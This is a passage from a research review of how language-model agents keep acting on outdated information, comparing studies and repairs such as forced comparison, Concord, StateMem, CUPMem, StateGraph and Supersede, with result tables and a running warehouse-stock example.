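In Wang and colleagues' belief-inertia experiment, the information the agent neglects is often in its latest observation, so the agent doesn't have to sort old values from new ones across a long history. For example, an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still needs to find one. The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents they had trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions.

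They questioned the agent with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the key currently in the box?" and read the scores $\ell$ that the model gave to each answer. A model may lean toward "yes" whatever it has read, so they subtracted its preference when asked without the history:

$$A = y\left[(\ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}}) - (\ell^{0}_{\text{yes}} - \ell^{0}_{\text{no}})\right].$$

The superscript 0 marks the scores without the history, and $y$ is 1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. $A$ is therefore positive when the belief is correct.

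The agents formed a false expectation when they acted and largely kept it after reading the result. $A$ went from near zero to strongly negative, then rose only slightly. Both kinds of agent showed this pattern. The length of the history wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the cases persisted when the researchers kept only the last two turns.

Unlike a linear probe, this method relies on the model's answer to a question, so the hidden states could still contain information about the observation when the score is negative. In a check of 100 cases, the answers agreed with the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

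When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the household to the context, the agents formed correct beliefs and succeeded more often. They could evidently act on the information when it was stated plainly. But the description gave them the answer, and perhaps other useful facts, so not all of the gain can be attributed to overcoming a false expectation.

The researchers also developed Estimate-Verify-Update, a method that doesn't need the correct answer. Before acting, the agent writes what it expected from its last action, compares that with the result, and writes a new description of the current state. The researchers prompted DeepSeek V3.2 to use the method and trained the two small Qwen models to use it. The table shows success rates on tasks in unfamiliar settings.

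| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 47.6% → 49.8% | 44.0% → 49.3% | 70.8% → 79.1% |
| VirtualHome | 12.8% → 13.6% | 19.4% → 36.9% | 24.8% → 36.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 57.8% → 60.9% | 42.9% → 50.3% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

DeepSeek's gains are small, and on VirtualHome the gain is one task out of 125. The gains are larger when compared with an agent that didn't reason before each action.

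Extra writing doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek scored 46.3% when it reflected several times before acting and 49.8% with the new method, which used fewer reasoning tokens. A shorter context may explain more of the improvement, because the agent's description of the state replaces most of its history. MEM1, which compresses the history but lacks the new method's estimate and comparison, scored 64.9% on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, against 70.8% for the new method. If MEM1 used the same Qwen2.5-3B model and training, which seems likely, compression alone would account for about two-thirds of the 18-point gain.

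The agent writes the "estimate" with the result already in its context, so it isn't a true prediction either. A shipping agent using this method would write down what it believed about Leeds and compare that with the log line. This might help even though the agent never predicted the transfer.

### When available information doesn't govern the action

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* tests whether an agent's actions make sense given the information that probes can find in the model. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, crosses a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The prompt shows the whole current grid and no history, so the agent has no superseded belief. The method would still be useful for testing whether stale beliefs persist.

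The researchers estimate a probability for each possible state $s$ from the hidden states, and infer from the agent's choices how much it values each state. Let $V(s, a)$ be the value of the state that action $a$ leads to. The gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

$$R = \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[V(s, a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s, a_t)].$$

It measures how much worse the chosen action is than the best one, judged by the agent's estimated beliefs and values.

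With the earlier Leeds costs, suppose a probe gave a probability of 0.31 that Leeds had enough stock. Ordering without checking would have an expected cost of 68.5, compared with 7.9 for rechecking, so the gap would be about 61. A large gap would suggest that the agent had registered the transfer but didn't act on it. If the probe gave 0.995 instead, ordering from Leeds would be the best choice and the gap would be zero, which would suggest that the agent still believed the old stock figure.

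Over 3,194 decisions on the grid, reasoning reduced the average gap between the model's actions and its estimated beliefs from 0.467 to 0.268. But the probe's accuracy at locating the agent on states it hadn't been fitted to also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. In the 2,465 decisions where the probes got the whole state right both before and after the model reasoned, the gap after reasoning still averaged 0.288.

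These gaps depend on the inferred values, but the value model correctly predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the agent was trying to achieve.

Experiments that changed the model's reasoning give more direct evidence. The researchers paired a grid with partial reasoning from a different decision, which had led to another action. The model gave that other action a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the original one 0.13 to 0.17. When the researchers instead pushed the hidden states toward a chosen action, the model took it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random push. The readable information they edited may not have controlled the action, or they may have edited it in the wrong way.

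*Computation, Not Memory* tests an agent that moves files while a background job locks and unlocks them. Each announcement from the job identifies the file that changed but not its new status, so the agent has to work that out from the history. In 75 test cases, the agent's earlier notes correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later announcement implied that it was now locked. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of these cases, compared with 10 when the researchers removed the notes and kept the rest of the history the same.

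When Qwen3-8B kept its notes but reasoned before acting, it still moved the locked file in 21 cases. The researchers also measured how much announcements, including those that a file had been unlocked, changed the agent's actions in the right direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Reasoning raised this score from 0.07 to 0.33. In a separate test, an accurate table of every file's status didn't provide the same benefit as the model's own reasoning. Both models in the study were small, but the result suggests that a shipping agent might need to reason about the stock when it places an order, even if the correct figure is already in its context.

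## What happens when the update is flagged, refreshed or stored as state

A repair can also test why an agent acts on stale information. If agents stop ordering from Leeds once a program marks the figure of 42 as out of date, they could evidently use the update but needed a cue. If they stop only when the program deletes the figure, its presence in the context was probably part of the problem. Researchers used the same logic when they redirected a model's attention, repeated the current value, or had an agent compare its expectations with the result. Other repairs change what an agent reads, what it stores, or how its developers train it. Most change several things at once, so when one works, researchers can rarely identify a single cause.

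### Four ways to handle a changed file

Liu and colleagues tested agents that search a folder of documents to answer a question. As described earlier, the agent reads an altered sentence and a program then restores the original, so the agent's context no longer matches the file. The researchers ran the same 40 tasks under four conditions:

- With no notice, the agent carries on with the old text in its context.
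- With an alert, the next tool output includes a line that names the modified file but doesn't describe the change.
- With a forced comparison, the agent can't answer until it has viewed the old and new wording together.
- With replacement, a program called Concord edits the agent's context. It swaps in the new text if the change is small. If the change is large, it removes the old text and requires the agent to read the file again.

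The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40, with the tokens used for all 40 tasks in brackets. In the last row, the file never changed.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 20 (590,000) | 15 (409,000) | 24 (563,000) |
| Alert | 26 (610,000) | 23 (431,000) | 31 (621,000) |
| Forced comparison | 36 (1,079,000) | 31 (663,000) | 38 (903,000) |
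| Replacement | 40 (503,000) | 40 (390,000) | 40 (525,000) |
| No change | 40 (285,000) | 40 (220,000) | 40 (411,000) |

In the no-notice condition, the agent isn't told about the change, so a wrong answer generally isn't persistence. Correct answers are also hard to interpret, because the agent may have reread the file by chance or known the answer from training.

The alert gives the agent a reason to check, and GLM did much better in the runs where it checked. It reread a file after the alert in 18 runs and answered correctly in 17 of them. In the other 22 runs it didn't reread, and it answered correctly in only 6. In 14 of those 22, the alert arrived only when the agent was already trying to answer. GLM chose when to reread, so the tasks in the two groups may differ in difficulty. A tester could measure the effect of rereading itself by forcing a reread after the alert in a random half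 of the runs.

The forced comparison comes closest to testing persistence, although it flags the update. The agent has both versions in its context and is told which is current, yet GLM failed nine tasks that it passed with replacement, and no tasks went the other way. That split is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), but Sonnet's four failures (p = 0.13) and DeepSeek's two (p = 0.5) could be. GLM's result fits the earlier evidence that an old value can compete with a new one in the same context. But the comparison also made the runs longer (GLM averaged 6.7 steps, up from 4.8 with replacement), and the agent had to rework its answer after seeing the new text.

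Replacing the old reading removes the conflict, much as the snapshot control does, so the perfect scores show that the agents could answer from correct text but not that they could reconcile two readings. Concord does not revise the agent's own plans, which did no visible harm in runs of four or five steps but might in longer ones.

Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the forced comparison and 9% fewer than giving no notice. However, these counts may understate how much computation it needs, because editing the context prevents the server from reusing some earlier results.

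### Marking facts as superseded

A program can also keep a separate record of what is currently true. Fan and colleagues built StateMem, in which a language model turns each message into short statements of fact, notes which statements depend on others, and marks existing statements that the message has superseded. A conventional program then flags every statement that depends on a superseded one for rechecking. The model that answers questions sees the active statements and the flags, but not the superseded statements.

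For Leeds, the record might contain "Leeds holds 42" and a statement that depends on it, "Leeds can fill the order". After the log line arrives, the program can flag the second statement automatically, but only if the model has recognized that the transfer supersedes the first. An agent that persists in a stale belief may fail at that step. StateMem may still help because it prompts the model to look for superseded facts after every message, when the agent would otherwise be working on an address.

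The table shows accuracy on StateMemBench, the benchmark with built-in mistakes.

| What the model receives | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Extracted facts only | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| Extracted facts, with superseded ones marked | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Full StateMem | 36.3% | 23.3% |
| StateMem without dependency flags | 37.3% | 22.2% |

With DeepSeek, the best alternative to StateMem was a search for passages with similar meaning, at 20.5%. With Qwen, a search method called GraphRAG reached 22.4%, which was not statistically different from StateMem. Marking superseded facts brought the largest gain for DeepSeek. The dependency flags made little difference overall but lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on the long conversations in which the old answer was still correct. Even with StateMem, DeepSeek gave the outdated answer to 49.1% of the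 questions.

Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler version, a prompt they call a wrapper. Before answering, the model writes out the history of each value the question involves, with turn numbers, in at most 250 words. It then applies four rules, including "later supersedes earlier" and a requirement to recalculate derived figures instead of quoting them. In the control condition, the model receives the same material and may write just as much before answering, but takes general notes and has no rules to apply. Comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of the structure.

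The researchers added the wrapper to six memory and search systems and tested each on 60 cases per benchmark. The following figures are averages over all six.

| Benchmark and model | System alone | With the control | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMemBench, Qwen | 16.4% | 29.7% | 57.5% |
| StateMemBench, DeepSeek | 19.7% | 50.3% | 70.6% |
| LongMemEval, Qwen | 26.0% | 22.9% | 40.7% |
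| LongMemEval, DeepSeek | 26.7% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

The wrapper raised individual systems' scores on StateMemBench by 32 to 67 points, and the structure accounted for 15 to 32 of those points. This is good evidence that tracing a value's history helps on that benchmark. But the same researchers wrote the rules and the traps, and they describe StateMem's margins there as an upper limit. The structure still helped Qwen on LongMemEval, which they didn't write, but its effect on DeepSeek ranged from −5 to +5 points.

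That last result weakens one of the paper's arguments about the cause. Turning on DeepSeek's reasoning for 50 LongMemEval questions changed accuracy from 84% to 76%, a difference that could easily be chance, while the wrapper raised the same model's accuracy on that benchmark by an average of 20.9 points. The paper concludes that the failures come from poor tracking of state rather than a lack of reasoning. But the control accounts for about 19 of the 20.9 points, so most of DeepSeek's gain came from the extra context and the chance to take notes, not from tracking state.

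When the whole conversation fits in the context, it seems better to work out the current state once the question is known. On the same scenarios, the wrapper scored at least 56.7% with Qwen, compared with 28.3% for StateMem's stored record. A 250-word summary written without knowing the question did worse than no wrapper. A shipping agent might do better to trace the stock at Leeds just before ordering than to rely on a general summary from step 7.

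### Deciding whether old memories still stand

Chao and colleagues built a memory program called CUPMem to handle the implied changes in their STALE benchmark. When a new conversation arrives, a language model labels each related old memory as kept, stale, replaced or unresolved. The program also searches for memories that the change could affect indirectly. For example, news of a broken leg should lead it to memories about commuting. It answers questions using only the memories that are still active.

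CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%.

| Question | GPT-4o-mini, Type I | With CUPMem | GPT-4o-mini, Type II | With CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30.0% | 91.0% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
| False premise | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Unprompted | 11.0% | 32.0% | 1.5% | 43.0% |

The improvement is smallest on the Type I unprompted questions, and both unprompted scores remain well below Gemini's 71% and 55%. A program that has marked the cycling memory as stale can easily reject a question that assumes the memory is still true. To recommend a taxi, it also has to retrieve the record of the injury and use it. If CUPMem only blocks the old memory, the model may give general travel advice, which STALE counts as a failure.

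The same researchers built the STALE benchmark and CUPMem, the repair evaluated on it. They fixed CUPMem's categories before the evaluation and designed them separately from the list of topics used to write the test cases, which reduces the risk that CUPMem was tailored to the benchmark. But STALE can't detect whether CUPMem retires memories too readily.

In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid over-updating by testing whether one belief depends on another. StateGraph uses a language model to assess whether a conclusion would still hold if its premise failed, and drops the conclusion only if it wouldn't hold and has no other support. A plan to ship from Leeds would normally be dropped along with the stock figure, but it would be kept if a delivery of 50 units had arrived in the meantime.

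The researchers compared StateGraph with their own version of CUPMem on 50 cases they had written. StateGraph identified the consequences of a change more accurately. Its F1 score was 6.9 points higher when the consequence was one step away and 26.0 points higher when it was at least three steps away. The result supports checking dependencies before discarding conclusions, but independent cases would make it more convincing.

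### Training a model to keep its notes current

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested whether training can improve how a model maintains its memory. The model reads a series of conversations one at a time and, after each, rewrites its notes in at most 300 characters. It then answers a question about a fact that changed, using only the notes. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of 78 LongMemEval questions when given the full conversations, but 77% when given only its notes.

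Many of these errors aren't persistence. When asked where a person named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, so it had lost the fact rather than kept an earlier one. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68% to 28% when Patel added unrelated conversations, and allowing the notes to be 24 times as long left it at 28%.

Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 artificial histories. In one, a user settles in Chicago and later mentions having moved to Atlanta. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Accuracy on the training tasks rose from 66% to 97%. On the 78 real questions, it rose from 9.0% (7 correct) to 16.7% (13 correct).

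The gain is too small to support the paper's claim that training closes the gap. The improvement has a p-value of 0.03 at best, if the trained model kept all seven of its earlier successes, and 0.07 if it lost one. The result also comes from a single training run. The software can penalize outdated answers, but this run only rewarded correct ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining errors were old values, so the model may simply have learned to keep more facts in its notes.

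### Knowing when to look again

Elapsed time alone is sometimes a good reason for an agent to recheck a fact. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested whether models consider elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool again.

They wrote and generated 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock markets to archives, each ending with a question that an earlier tool output could answer. Every conversation had three versions with different gaps before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement. They scored each model by

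$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of needed calls made} + \text{share of unneeded calls avoided}\right),$$

so a model that always called the tool, or never did, would score 50%.

None of the 18 models scored much above 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps led most models to call tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was needed. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, perhaps because they treated the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning rarely mentioned time.

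A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Rules with examples clearly helped o3 and o4-mini, but few other models. Training on people's preferences produced large gains in open models with up to 8 billion parameters. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the low scores may not hold for current ones. The results suggest that adding a timestamp to the reading of 42 may not be enough unless the agent also has a rule for using it.

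### Tests on actions and tests on answers

Most of these repairs have only been tested on how models answer questions.

| Repair | What the system had to do in the test |
|---|---|
| Alert, forced comparison and Concord | Search files with tools, then answer a question |
| StateMem and its wrapper | Answer questions about conversations |
| CUPMem | Answer questions or give advice |
| StateGraph | Revise stored facts, plans and pending actions in written cases, and answer questions |
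| Supersede | Keep notes, then answer a question |
| Training and prompts about elapsed time | Decide whether to call a tool |

Concord's agents used tools but couldn't change anything outside their own context. The clearest evidence on agents that take actions comes from simpler repairs in the experiments described earlier, such as showing the agent the current insurance policy, removing outdated memories of the frozen lake, or returning the stored result of each action in *Experience Rot*. The belief-inertia method and training on changed command-line tasks also improved how agents acted.

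Each of these repairs either gives the agent current information or prompts it to compare old information with new. None was tested on an unflagged tool output like the Leeds log line, so nobody knows how much they would reduce persistence in that case.

### What the repairs cost

Some repairs need many extra model calls. StateMem makes one for every message, which is about 600 for a typical long conversation in StateMemBench. The wrapper adds none. StateGraph used 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for an ordinary memory search. The version of CUPMem built by StateGraph's developers used 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds, though the original might be more efficient.

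For a single important action, querying again often takes less work than keeping a record of everything. At Leeds, for example, a developer could require a stock query before every order. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in *CASEL* that makes agents reread old evidence before acting, but they did not use the rule in their simulation.

Automatic repair also requires identifying what a change affects. Concord can link a file edit to the lines an agent has read, but its prototype detects only edits made with one particular tool. To repair the stock figure, it would need a similar link to the warehouse database. If it had access only to the shipping log, it would also need a rule that a transfer out of Leeds lowers the stock there. StateMemBench states dependencies explicitly, so StateMem's scores don't show how well it would find unstated ones.

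A refresh can restore an outdated belief. If the stock system updates only overnight, a program that refreshes the reading at step 8 would fetch 42 again and present it as current, which would give the agent a reason to dismiss the log line. Liu and colleagues didn't test this risk, because the latest version of the file was correct in all 40 of their tasks. A fairer test of any repair would include sources that update late, changes that don't matter and reports that someone later retracts.
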